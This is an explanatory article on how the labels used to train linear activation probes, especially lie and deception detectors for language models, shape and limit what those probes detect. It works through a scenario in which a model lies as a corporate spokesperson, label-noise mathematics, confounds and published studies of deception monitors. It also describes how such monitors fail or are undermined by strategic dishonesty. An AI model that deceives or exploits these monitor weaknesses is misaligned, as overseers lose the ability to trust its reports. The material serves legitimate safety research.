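# How training labels limit what a probe can show about a language model

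## What is a probe, and where do its labels come from?

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from the internal state of a neural network. Researchers fit it to examples with known answers and then run it on examples where the answer is unknown. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey, traces the first cases to 2015 work on word embeddings (fixed lists of numbers that stand for words). Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio named the linear version in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). Their probes did not affect the network's training and only measured how well a flat boundary could separate the classes at each layer.

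Researchers have since used probes more ambitiously, to look for properties of large language models such as deception or a model's awareness that someone is testing it. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, give two reasons for looking inside the model. The reasoning that a model writes out does not always match what led it to its answer, and a probe needs a small fraction of the computing that a second model would need to monitor the same conversations.

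But the training examples need labels, and nobody can look up the correct ones for these properties. The labels come instead from a substitute, such as a second model's verdict or the fact that a researcher told the model to lie. We call this substitute the teacher.

Suppose a model's system prompt (the instructions that come before a user's first message) casts it as press spokesperson for Aldermere Foods, an invented maker of baby cereal. According to the prompt, the company's own tests in March found lead in the oat cereal, nobody outside the company knows, and the spokesperson must protect the brand. A journalist asks whether the company has found lead in any product, and the model answers that the company's tests have found none. Most readers would say that the model lied. A lie-detecting probe should presumably give this reply a high score, but whether it does depends on how similar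 replies were labeled in its training data.

### Activations, layers and tokens

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. An activation is that vector at one layer for one token. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, writes the activation at layer ℓ for token t as h_ℓ(x_t). It is a list of d numbers, with d in the thousands for most current models. Each token's activation can draw on everything earlier in the text, so the activation for the last word of the spokesperson's denial can also contain some information about the lead result.

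A ten-token reply in an eighty-layer model yields 800 activations, and researchers have to choose which to use. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) chose by experiment. They ran LLaMA-2-13B, a model from Meta, on a false statement that Chicago is in Canada. They then replaced single activations with those from a run on a true version about Toronto, and measured how far each replacement moved the model's output from "false" towards "true". Activations over the end of the statement and its closing punctuation mattered, so they used the activation at the punctuation token in layer 15. A simpler and common method is to try many layers and keep the one that scores best on held-out examples. This choice already depends on the source of the training labels, because the same source labels the held-out examples.

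A probe can use only the last token, score every token and average the scores, or learn how to weight the tokens. The deception probe in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) averages over every token of the response, including the reasoning. It also matters which tokens are left out. Bajwa and Poesio's deception examples open with a system prompt that calls the assistant either honest or deceptive, and a probe with access to those words could score perfectly just by detecting the adjective. They therefore give the probe only part of the assistant's reply, 7 tokens out of 56 in their worked example. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because activations over the reply can still contain information about the adjective.

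### Two ways to fit a probe

A linear probe turns an activation h into a score s = w·h + b, where w is a vector of d weights and b is a constant. Training means finding w and b.

Logistic regression finds the w and b that minimise the average of log(1 + e^(−y·s)) over the training examples, where s is an example's score and y is +1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones. An example well on the right side of the boundary adds almost nothing to that average, while one far on the wrong side adds roughly the absolute value of its score. The problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. People usually add a penalty on large weights to keep w from fitting chance patterns in the sample. The language model's weights stay fixed during training.

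The other method needs no search. It subtracts the mean of the negative activations from the mean of the positive ones, so w = μ⁺ − μ⁻. When the examples come in matched pairs, whatever both members of a pair share cancels out. Marks and Tegmark give a geometric argument for this difference in means. If truth lies along one direction and an unrelated feature lies along another that is not at right angles to it, logistic regression tilts w away from the truth direction to remove the interference, while the difference in means does not. The tilt separates this particular sample better but gets the truth direction wrong.

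In their tests, the two methods classified about equally well. On Llama-3.1-8B, Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression was better at detecting deception and high-stakes situations, while difference in means was better at detecting sycophancy (deferring to a user's false belief). They attributed this reversal partly to the data.

Either way, the formulas use only the activations and the labels y. The target property doesn't appear in them, so the probe learns to detect whatever goes with y, whether y marks lies or happens to mark replies to a certain style of system prompt.

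### Scoring a probe

The usual measure of a probe's performance is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect ranking gives 1, random guessing gives 0.5, and a value near 0 means the probe ranks almost perfectly in reverse. AUROC doesn't require a threshold, so it is useful for comparing probes whose raw scores are on different scales.

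A probe used as an alarm needs a threshold, and a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a useful one exists. Suppose the top 10% of honest replies outscore every lie, and every lie outscores the remaining 90%. The AUROC is 0.9, but any threshold that leaves 99% of honest replies unflagged misses every lie. A second measure is therefore needed, the detection rate (or recall) at a fixed false positive rate, often 1%. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) argues for this measure where monitoring is costly. Even a 1% rate is high when lies are rare. If 10,000 replies include ten lies, it allows about a hundred false alarms.

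The measure is also sensitive to how the threshold is set. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, reported that their deception probe caught at least 96% of cases at a 1% false positive rate. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) replicated the work, found a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold, and got 73.2% after correcting it.

Both measures treat the labels as the answer key. (Control tasks, which train a probe on deliberately meaningless labels, test how much it can memorise, and that is a separate worry.)

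### Properties of the text, the world and the model

A probe's labels can describe properties of the text, the world, or the model. The topic of the Aldermere transcript, food safety, is a property of the text, and anyone can confirm it by reading the transcript. Parts of speech and sentiment are also properties of the text, and much of the older probing work dealt with properties of this kind. Whether the denial is true is a question about the world. The answer depends on what the laboratory found, and somebody with access to the results could check. Whether the model believes its own denial to be false is a question about the model, and neither the transcript nor a laboratory report can settle it.

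*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests honesty separately from accuracy. A model is inaccurate if what it believes differs from the truth. It lies if it states something that differs from what it believes and means the listener to accept the statement. A model with a mistaken belief can therefore say something false without lying, or tell a lie that happens to be true. Labels for truth therefore can't replace labels for lying, and a teacher that knows the truth still needs a separate source for what the model believes. Ren and colleagues take a model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently when it isn't under pressure to lie, which is one working definition of belief among several.

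A further limit applies to all three kinds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that high accuracy shows that the information can be decoded but does not show that the model uses it.

When a label describes a property of the model, it also matters who wrote the text. On-policy text is text the probed model generated. Off-policy text comes from people or another model, or from a researcher who inserts it into the model's reply, which is called prefilling. The Aldermere model's denial is false whether the model generated it or a researcher inserted it, but only in the first case did the model's own processing produce it.

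On-policy text also has a drawback, which is that the system prompt can reveal the label. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as a persona such as a staunch flat-earther. The true answers then all followed one kind of system prompt and the false answers another, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. To remove this clue, they prefilled both answers under the persona's prompt. On Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC of a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had built from honest and dishonest instructions fell from 0.862 to 0.438, and that of a probe from Cooney and colleagues fell from 0.901 to 0.328. A probe trained on paired true and false replies to the same prompt fell only from 0.906 to 0.901. Under the persona's prompt, the true answer is also improbable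 and goes against the instructions, so the drops may have more than one cause. Still, all of these probes are linear, and von Klinski and colleagues regard their training data as the biggest difference between them.

### Six teachers and one denial

The substitutes in use fall into six groups.

- An existing tool, such as a sentiment classifier or an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's transcripts), reads each example, and its verdict becomes the label.
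- Independent records, such as a table of cities and their countries, settle whether a statement is true.
- A contrast pair is two inputs that a researcher makes to differ only in the target property, and each input takes its label from its side of the pair.
- The model's own sampled behaviour supplies a label when researchers put a question to it several times, usually in a neutral setting, and compare the answers with the text at issue.
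- A constructed scenario gives the model a reason to show the property, and the design of the scenario determines the label.
- Anomaly detection does without labels: it models what ordinary activations look like and flags whatever lies far from them.

Given the Aldermere transcript, they return the following.

| Teacher | What it compares | Label for the denial |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | The reply with the instructions | Deceptive |
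| Independent records | The reply with published test results | None, since the company is invented |
| Contrast pair | The transcript with a twin whose instructions report clean tests | Deceptive |
| Sampled behaviour | The reply with the model's neutral answers | None without the instructions; probably deceptive with them |
| Constructed scenario | The situation with the designer's plan | Deceptive |
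| Anomaly detection | The activations with those from ordinary use | Unusual, perhaps |

Small changes to the setup would change several of these labels. If the judge saw only the reply, it would have nothing to object to. If Aldermere were a real company with a clean public record, the records teacher would label the denial true. Judges also make mistakes even when they see everything. When Ren and colleagues redid the judge's steps by hand on 150 examples, their verdicts on lying agreed with the automated ones 86.4% of the time.

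In a contrast pair, the researcher knows for certain which version is which. Bajwa and Poesio use a test set of 27 such scenarios, in which the question and answer are byte-for-byte identical and only the background in the system prompt changes. The label "deceptive" then means only that the answer came with a background that makes it deceptive, and the model may not have processed that background as the researcher assumes.

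Von Klinski and colleagues establish what a model believes by sampling five answers to the bare question under a plain assistant prompt. This works for the shape of the Earth, but not for the Aldermere model, whose information about the lead comes only from its instructions. Without those instructions the model has no belief to contradict, and with them it answers under the same pressure that produced the denial. MASK has a category of this type, in which the system prompt privately supplies the facts. Ren and colleagues run no belief questions on it, reasoning that the prompt already provides the facts.

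Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that a model believes a prompt like this. They take a MASK prompt of the same type, in which a secret service agent hides a security breach from the President, and show the reply of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which includes stage directions about the agent's ramrod posture. The benchmark's rule would mark the reply dishonest, but Smith and colleagues think the model may simply be writing fiction, much as an actor says false things on stage without deceiving the audience. If they are right, the judge, the pair and the scenario all label the Aldermere denial wrongly, and their agreement doesn't support the label, since all three rely on the assumption that the model took its instructions as fact. An anomaly detector doesn't rely on that assumption, but it might well flag an honest spokesperson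 too, because press-office role-play is rare in ordinary use.

The labels disagree because the teachers check different things (the instructions, the public record, a designer's intention), and none of them checks the belief directly. Even when labels agree, it can be unclear what a probe has learned from them. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) set up a game in which a model sees a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the answer the game prescribes are always the same, so these two teachers give identical labels. Jayabahu fitted two probes to ally trials alone on Llama-3.1-8B, under different wordings of the system prompt. Both reached 100% accuracy on held-out ally trials. On the same set of rival trials, where the true bit and the prescribed answer differ, one probe ranked the true bit with an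 AUROC of 0.986 and the other with 0.080. This is a toy game with the bit written into the prompt, and the result doesn't measure how often real probes fail this way, but it shows that a perfect score can leave open which of two properties a probe is following.

Suppose a probe matches its teacher on 95% of examples, and the teacher matches the target property on 86%. The probe then matches the target on between 81% and 91% of examples, depending on how much the two sets of errors overlap. Researchers can measure the 86% when the target is a property of the text or the world, but nobody has that number for a belief. The thesis to test is therefore that a probe's high accuracy shows that it agrees with its teacher, and shows agreement with the target property only as far as the teacher tracks that property.

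## How does a wrong label change a probe?

The effect of a wrong label on a probe depends on whether the probe can predict the error. Suppose an LLM judge labels a thousand spokesperson transcripts like the Aldermere one and gets a hundred wrong. If the errors are random, they share no pattern that a probe could learn. But if the judge labels a reply deceptive whenever the system prompt asks for secrecy, and honest otherwise, it mislabels every honest reply under a secrecy prompt and every lie told without one. A probe can then reproduce those errors by detecting secrecy instructions.

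Random label errors are equally likely on every example of a given true class. Systematic errors recur on a recognisable kind of example. Two sets of labels with the same error rate can therefore produce very different probes. For a difference-in-means probe, a short calculation shows how much they differ.

### The direction formula

Let y be 1 if the model believes its statement to be false and 0 otherwise. Let c be 1 if the system prompt asks for secrecy and 0 otherwise. Here c is a confound, a feature that goes with the label in the training data but isn't the target property. Assume that every activation has the form

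x = y·u + c·v + noise

where u is the vector that lying adds and v is the vector that a secrecy instruction adds. Real activations contain many more features, which needn't add up this neatly, but two are enough to show the mechanism.

Call the teacher's label T. Among the replies with T = 1, the average value of y is the fraction that really are lies, P(y=1 | T=1), so the mean activation of this group is P(y=1 | T=1)·u + P(c=1 | T=1)·v, plus the average noise. The group with T = 0 has a mean of the same form. A difference-in-means probe subtracts one from the other, and if the noise has the same average in both groups, it cancels:

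w = Δy·u + Δc·v

Here Δy = P(y=1 | T=1) − P(y=1 | T=0), and Δc is the same difference for the confound.

Random errors can shorten the probe's vector w without changing its direction. Suppose half the replies are lies, and secrecy prompts are equally common among lies and honest replies. With perfect labels, Δy is 1, Δc is 0 and w = u. If a random 10% of the labels are wrong, lies make up 90% of the replies labeled deceptive and 10% of those labeled honest. Δy then falls to 0.8 while Δc stays at 0, so w = 0.8u. The probe still ranks all replies in the same order as it did with perfect labels.

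van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *An Average Classification Algorithm*, prove a general version of this. Flipping each label with probability σ multiplies the mean vector by 1 − 2σ, which leaves the resulting classifier unchanged for any σ below one half. If a confound already went with the lies, random flips would shrink Δc by the same factor as Δy, so they neither create a confound nor remove one.

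When the judge labels by secrecy, T always equals c, so Δc = 1. If 90% of the replies under secrecy prompts are lies, and 10% of the others are, then Δy is again 0.8. This judge mislabels 10% of replies, the same rate as with the random flips, but now w = 0.8u + v. If u and v are equally long and at right angles, w is 51 degrees from u and closer to v.

With both lengths set to 1 and the noise ignored, the probe gives these scores.

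| Reply | Score |
|---|---|
| Lie, secrecy prompt | 1.8 |
| Honest, secrecy prompt | 1.0 |
| Lie, no secrecy prompt | 0.8 |
| Honest, no secrecy prompt | 0 |

The probe gives an honest reply under a secrecy prompt a higher score than a lie told without one. A threshold halfway between the mean scores of the two labeled groups falls at 0.9, and with that threshold the probe reproduces the judge's labels exactly. It classifies about 90% of the training replies correctly. On new data where secrecy prompts are equally common among lies and honest replies, it is right only half the time. Its AUROC on the new data is 0.75 because lying still raises the score somewhat.

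The damage also depends on how strongly the model represents the confound. If v were half as long as u, a secrecy prompt would add only 0.25 to the score while a lie still added 0.8, and every lie would outscore every honest reply. A small systematic error can therefore be harmless. Van Rooyen and colleagues show that contaminating a fraction of the data adds a second vector to the mean, but that the classifier's error rate doesn't change as long as the shift is smaller than its margin (roughly, how far its scores can move before any decision flips).

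### Shifts measured in real models

Several direct measurements come from work on steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its output. Researchers often compute them with the same subtraction of means. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) compares vectors from corrupted data with vectors from clean data. Random corruption and mislabeling didn't systematically change the vector's direction, but coordinated corruption towards another behavior did. Corruption could also change the vector's effective length. This matters for steering even when the direction is right, but a change in length alone doesn't affect a probe's AUROC.

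*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) gives an idea of how far skewed training data can turn a direction. The experiment used ten concepts and two training sets of equal size, one with a natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single group of topics. On the skewed set, a steering vector computed from means had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Its steering score was 0.306, compared with 0.565 on the balanced set. Removing the topic component, using the known topics, raised the score on the skewed set to 0.583.

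The problem in that experiment was the choice of examples, so Δc can be large even when every label is correct. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found a similar case in a dataset of human and ChatGPT text in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). The AI text was more likely to end in a period, and the human text in a space. They trained a logistic regression probe on this dataset and ran it on 2.8 million tokens of general text, where it was most active on punctuation.

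With correct labels, a researcher can fix this by adding counterexamples, such as human text that ends in a period. This doesn't work when the label error is systematic, because the counterexamples are mislabeled too. For example, an honest reply under a secrecy prompt would teach a probe to separate lying from secrecy if it were labeled correctly, but the judge has labeled it deceptive.

Some labels coincide with a confound by design. If researchers label a reply by whether the instruction was honest or deceptive, then Δc = 1 for the instruction itself. As a control, Jayabahu inserted replies that stated no value, so none was more of a lie than any other. Probes reading activations over those replies could still separate the two instructions. A high AUROC for "the instruction was deceptive" is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects lies.

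The formula applies to difference in means, and logistic regression is harder to predict. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) describes a 2010 result by Long and Servedio, who found a dataset that a straight line separates perfectly, but on which random label flips at any rate above zero can reduce logistic regression to guessing. The dataset is a worst case made of three carefully placed points, and a strong penalty on large weights protects against it by pushing the solution towards the difference in means. It is therefore reasonable to expect random errors to leave the direction unchanged in logistic regression, but this is proven only for difference in means.

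Logistic regression can also use a confound that it doesn't need. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that a max-margin probe can do this even when the features of the target property separate the classes perfectly on their own. A max-margin probe places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. If the confound predicts the correct class for those examples, the probe gives it some weight, because doing so moves the boundary further from them. Logistic regression approaches the same solution on separable data if training runs long enough.

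Work on training whole models also distinguishes the two types of error. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a study of strong "student" models trained on a weaker model's labels, includes an experiment with linear probes. The labels contained errors that the student could imitate perfectly, random noise, or a mixture of the two. The study concludes that the structure of the errors matters a great deal, as well as their number. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites a 2022 finding that BERT, an older language model, tolerated synthetic label noise but performed substantially worse under realistic noise that depended on the content of each example.

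### Test labels with the same errors

Researchers usually split one labeled dataset into a training part and a test part, so the test labels have the same types of error as the training labels. For example, 20% of the labels might be wrong in both parts.

| Errors in the labels | What the probe follows | Measured accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | The target property | 80% | 100% |
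| Systematic | The target property | 80% | 100% |
| Systematic | The teacher's rule | 100% | 80% |

When label errors are random, nothing in a reply predicts them, so no probe can be expected to score above 80% on fresh examples. The perfect probe in the top row scores 80%, even though it is more accurate than the labels used to score it. When the errors are systematic, the copy of the teacher scores 100% and the perfect probe looks worse. A researcher who uses these scores to choose a layer or a training method will choose the one that produced the copy.

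AUROC has a similar ceiling. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, work it out for contaminated classes. Let α be the fraction of examples labeled positive that are really negative, and β the fraction labeled negative that are really positive. Then

measured AUROC = (1 − α − β) · true AUROC + (α + β)/2

Suppose we draw one example at random from each labeled group. With probability (1−α)(1−β), both labels are right, and the chance that the probe's ranking matches the labels is its true AUROC. With probability αβ, both labels are wrong, and the chance of a match is one minus the true AUROC. In the remaining cases, the two examples really belong to the same class, so the chance is one half. Weighting each chance by the probability of its case and adding the results gives the formula.

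With α = β = 0.1, a perfect probe has a measured AUROC of 0.90, while a probe at chance still has 0.5. The factor 1 − α − β equals Δy, so random errors pull the measured AUROC towards 0.5 in the same proportion as they shorten the probe's vector. When α + β is below 1, the measured AUROC increases linearly with the AUROC on clean labels, so the probe that scores higher on noisy labels also scores higher on clean ones, apart from sampling error.

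All of this assumes that mislabeled examples are typical members of their true class. Systematic errors violate this assumption, so the measured AUROC can exceed the ceiling. For example, the secrecy probe above has a measured AUROC of 1 on labels with α = β = 0.1.

Ren and colleagues' hand labels for lying disagreed with the automated labels on 13.6% of examples. If the hand labels are right, and the automated labels' errors are random and equally common for lies and non-lies, a perfect probe would score about 0.864 against the automated labels. A probe that scored 0.95 would have to be predicting some of those errors. A probe that scored below 0.864 could also be predicting some of them while getting other examples wrong.

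α and β aren't the rates at which a teacher makes mistakes, and the difference is large when lies are rare. Suppose 1% of replies are lies and a judge mislabels 1% of each class at random. Out of 10,000 replies, the judge correctly flags 99 lies and wrongly flags 99 honest replies. Half the flagged replies are therefore honest, α is 0.5, and a perfect probe measures about 0.75, although the judge is right 99% of the time.

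Some researchers estimate the error rate of their labels. For *Telling FIBS*, Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, reread random samples of the labeled transcripts (another model stood in where its safety filters intervened). The estimated rate of wrong labels was 0.74% (95% interval 0.57% to 0.99%). If those errors were random and evenly split between classes of equal size, they would lower a perfect probe's AUROC only to about 0.993. But the audit counts disagreements between the stored label and the auditing model, so it misses wrong labels that the auditing model agrees with. Those shared mistakes are more likely to be systematic, since two judges will rarely make the same random mistake on the same transcript.

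### Why more labels help with only one type of error

The sampling error of a mean over n examples is proportional to 1/√n. Random label flips at rate σ multiply the signal by 1 − 2σ, so restoring the original ratio of signal to sampling error takes 1/(1 − 2σ)² times as many labels. This is about 1.6 times as many at a 10% error rate, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%. More labels can compensate for random errors at any rate below 50%, but at 50% the two labeled groups have the same composition and no number of labels helps.

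If the judge who goes by secrecy labels more transcripts, the sampling error shrinks just as fast, but the mean converges on 0.8u + v, so ten thousand labels give a more precise estimate of the wrong direction. Asking the same judge to label each transcript five times and taking the majority doesn't help either, because the majority vote removes occasional slips, but the judge still labels by secrecy.

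A lower Δc would help. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) discusses such a confound in a task where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. If the model's failures fall mostly in one class, a vector meant to separate success from failure ends up separating the two answers. One proposed remedy is to balance the pools of successes and failures by class, so that the direction between the answers cancels. This requires that somebody has identified the confound and that there are examples where the label and the confound differ. If a teacher's label always equals the confound, its data contains no such examples.

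Content-dependent errors aren't always this harmful. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan prove that when the chance of an error depends on the example, any method that converges on the best classifier for the noisy labels also converges on the best one for the clean labels. They prove a similar result for AUROC under a broad range of errors that also depend on the true class.

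Suppose the judge mislabels 30% of the honest replies under secrecy prompts and makes no other errors. A flexible enough classifier with enough data can still learn the right label for these replies, because most of them have it. It couldn't do so if the judge mislabeled all of them. A difference-in-means probe doesn't use local majorities, so even the 30% errors affect it, however many labels there are. If lies and secrecy prompts each make up half the data and are unrelated, these errors raise Δc from 0 to about 0.15 and turn the probe's direction slightly.

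### How few positive examples are enough?

For rare behavior, having too few labels can be a problem even when all of them are right. In *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested how well probes work with very few positive examples. They presented the work at a 2025 workshop, and it reappeared in October 2026 as *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*.

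They used two tasks. For spam detection, they trained probes on the activations of Gemma-2-9b, a Google model, as it processed emails from Enron. For honesty, they used Llama 3.3 70B on the MASK benchmark. In both tasks, they kept only examples that the model could answer correctly. They varied the number of positive training examples and combined them with either an equal number of negatives or a large fixed number (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty). The test sets were half positive and half negative. They also tested the spam probes on text messages, which the probes hadn't seen in training.

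The table gives the average change from using the large set of negatives, for the five probe designs with the highest AUROC. Recall is at a 1% false positive rate.

| Task | Positives | Change in AUROC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email spam | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Email spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Honesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Honesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Text-message spam | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
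| Text-message spam | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

Extra negative examples helped most when positive ones were scarcest, but the benefit mostly did not carry over to text messages. Doubling the number of positives with examples written by another model also helped, but adding many more made the probes worse.

The variance of a difference in means suggests why the gains in AUROC fade. It is proportional to 1/n + 1/m for n positives and m negatives. With five of each, this sum is 0.4. Raising the negatives to 1,750 cuts it to about 0.2, but adding more can't bring it below 0.2 because the five positives alone contribute 1/5. With a hundred positives, the variance is already so small that halving it makes little difference to AUROC.

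The study never varies the errors in the labels. Its motivating case is a handful of verified instances of misbehavior, and for a property like deception, verification is the hard part. A few mistakes among the many negatives have little effect. If 1% of the negatives are undetected lies of the ordinary sort, β is 0.01 and a perfect probe still scores 0.995. Mistakes matter more among the few positives. With five positives, a single wrong example contributes a fifth of the positive mean, including whatever is peculiar to that transcript. If each of the five has a 10% chance of being wrong, there is a 41% chance that at least one is.

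Five correct positives can also mislead a probe if they all came from the same judge. If that judge notices lies only under secrecy prompts, all five positives will be real lies with secrecy prompts. Ordinary replies rarely have such prompts, so Δc is close to 1 even though every positive label is right. Adding another thousand ordinary replies as negatives does not change that.

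## Can a probe be more accurate than its labels?

A probe can be more accurate than its labels if the label errors are random, because random errors don't change the probe's direction. Most labelers also make systematic errors, and whether a probe reproduces those depends on what the model's activations contain.

Suppose the model has one clear direction for "this statement is false". A probe that uses this direction will match most of the labels. Matching the wrong labels too would take many small adjustments to the probe's weights, which the usual penalty on large weights discourages. Training therefore only has to find a direction that already exists in the model, and labels with many mistakes can be enough for that.

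A probe may not be more accurate than its labels, because the activations may contain a direction for what the labeler would say as well as a direction for the truth, and the first fits the labels better.

### Direct translators and human simulators

The best-known account of this problem is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). Its example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. A second part, the reporter, learns from human answers to say whether the diamond is still there. Ideally, the reporter becomes a "direct translator", which reads the answer off the predictor's own knowledge. It may instead become a "human simulator", which works out what a person watching the video would conclude. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the direct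 translator says the diamond is gone, while the human simulator says it is still there.

Any mistake in the human answers favors the simulator, because it reproduces the mistake and the translator doesn't. One remedy is to train only on easy questions, where people are sure of the answer. But if the answers contain no mistakes, both reporters match them perfectly, so the labels don't favor either one. The result then depends on which reporter the training method tends to find.

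Christiano and colleagues consider this tie a more fundamental obstacle than the mistakes. A training method that already favored the translator would tolerate some errors. For example, if 10,000 examples were enough to learn the translator, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be acceptable.

Their reporter is a large network that could simulate a person on its own. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum, so it can copy the labeler only if the model has already done most of the simulation. This is plausible for a language model, since predicting what people write requires some representation of what they think. In the Aldermere case, the model could represent "the company found lead" and "a reader would call this reply a lie" as separate directions, and the LLM judge's labels would fit the second more closely.

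### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models to test a related distinction. They fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Each model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and follows a faulty rule when it contains the name Bob. Under one such rule, the model treats the largest city in a region as its capital. Under another, it accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high.

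They then trained probes on Alice's prompts alone. The model answers those prompts correctly, so a probe could learn to detect either the correct answer or the model's output. Bob's prompts show which one it learned, because a probe that predicts the model's output will repeat Bob's errors, while one that detects the correct answer will still give it.

The measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

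PGR = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. A PGR of 1 means that the probe being tested matches the ceiling on Bob's prompts, and 0 means that it does no better than the probe trained on Bob's faulty answers.

The best method recovered 89% of the gap. It gives the model each prompt twice, once with each possible answer appended, and fits a logistic regression to both sets of activations together. Ordinary logistic regression on the last token of the prompt recovered 81%. In a harder test, the probes were trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered 75% of the gap.

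The table gives the best method's PGR on each dataset except the one on city populations, whose easy questions all have the same answer.

| Questions | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy to Bob's hard |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Multiplication | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Addition | 0.92 | 0.81 |
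| Squaring | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Modular addition | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Subtraction | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Science questions | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Capitals | 1.10 | −1.03 |
| Authors of books | 1.54 | −2.76 |

The negative PGR values mean little because the formula divides by the gap between floor and ceiling, which is very small in these cases. On the harder test, the floor and ceiling are 0.89 and 0.93 for capitals, and both are 0.64 for authors. The subtraction result is more informative because the gap is wider, with a floor of 0.37 and a ceiling of 0.90. The probe still does poorly there, since a PGR of 0.49 corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.63.

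The choice of layer also mattered. Probes on middle layers usually predicted the correct answer, but some on later layers predicted the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose probe scored nearly as high on Alice's prompts as the best layer's probe. Choosing the layer with the highest score is riskier, because a supervised probe's score on Alice's prompts poorly predicted its score on Bob's.

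*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeated the experiment on Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer, and found the same basic result. Probes trained on Alice's prompts exceeded 0.70 AUROC on Bob's hard questions.

These experiments show that a probe can be more accurate than the model's own answers, but not that it can be more accurate than its labels, since Alice's labels were all correct. Mallen and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, which is closer to the case of faulty labels. They trained probes on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts and tested them on Alice's prompts. These probes didn't follow the model's output either, although it was now correct. The most likely explanation is that the model represents Bob's rule even when Alice is answering, and that the probes had learned that rule from Bob's labels.

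The models are also artificial, in that each has only two characters to keep track of. Mallen and colleagues think it implausible that an ordinary model represents every character's beliefs in every context. Varied wording also made the task harder. On Mistral 7B, the average PGR across probing methods fell from 0.63 with one question format to 0.41 with a mixture.

### Students of weak supervisors

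*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* directly tests training on faulty labels. In its main experiments, a small model learned a task from correct labels and then labeled new examples, and a larger model learned from those labels, including the errors. Performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0% here if the larger model is only as accurate as the small one, and 100% if it is as accurate as the large model trained on correct labels.

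When a GPT-2-level model supplied the labels, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language benchmarks. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, raised this to nearly 80%. But on predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

One of the experiments trained a linear probe on a frozen vision model, using image labels from AlexNet, an early classifier with 56.6% accuracy. The vision model itself had been trained without class labels. The probe reached 64.2% accuracy, compared with 74.9% for a probe trained on correct labels. A linear probe can therefore be more accurate than its labels even when their errors are realistic, although this probe's gain over AlexNet was less than half that of the probe trained on correct labels.

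The students still copied some of their supervisors' errors, because they often agreed with the supervisors on more examples than the supervisors got right. Larger students copied fewer errors. On the language tasks, stopping training when true accuracy peaked would have given a PGR about 15 percentage points higher than training to the end. This suggests that students learned the task first and the supervisor's errors later.

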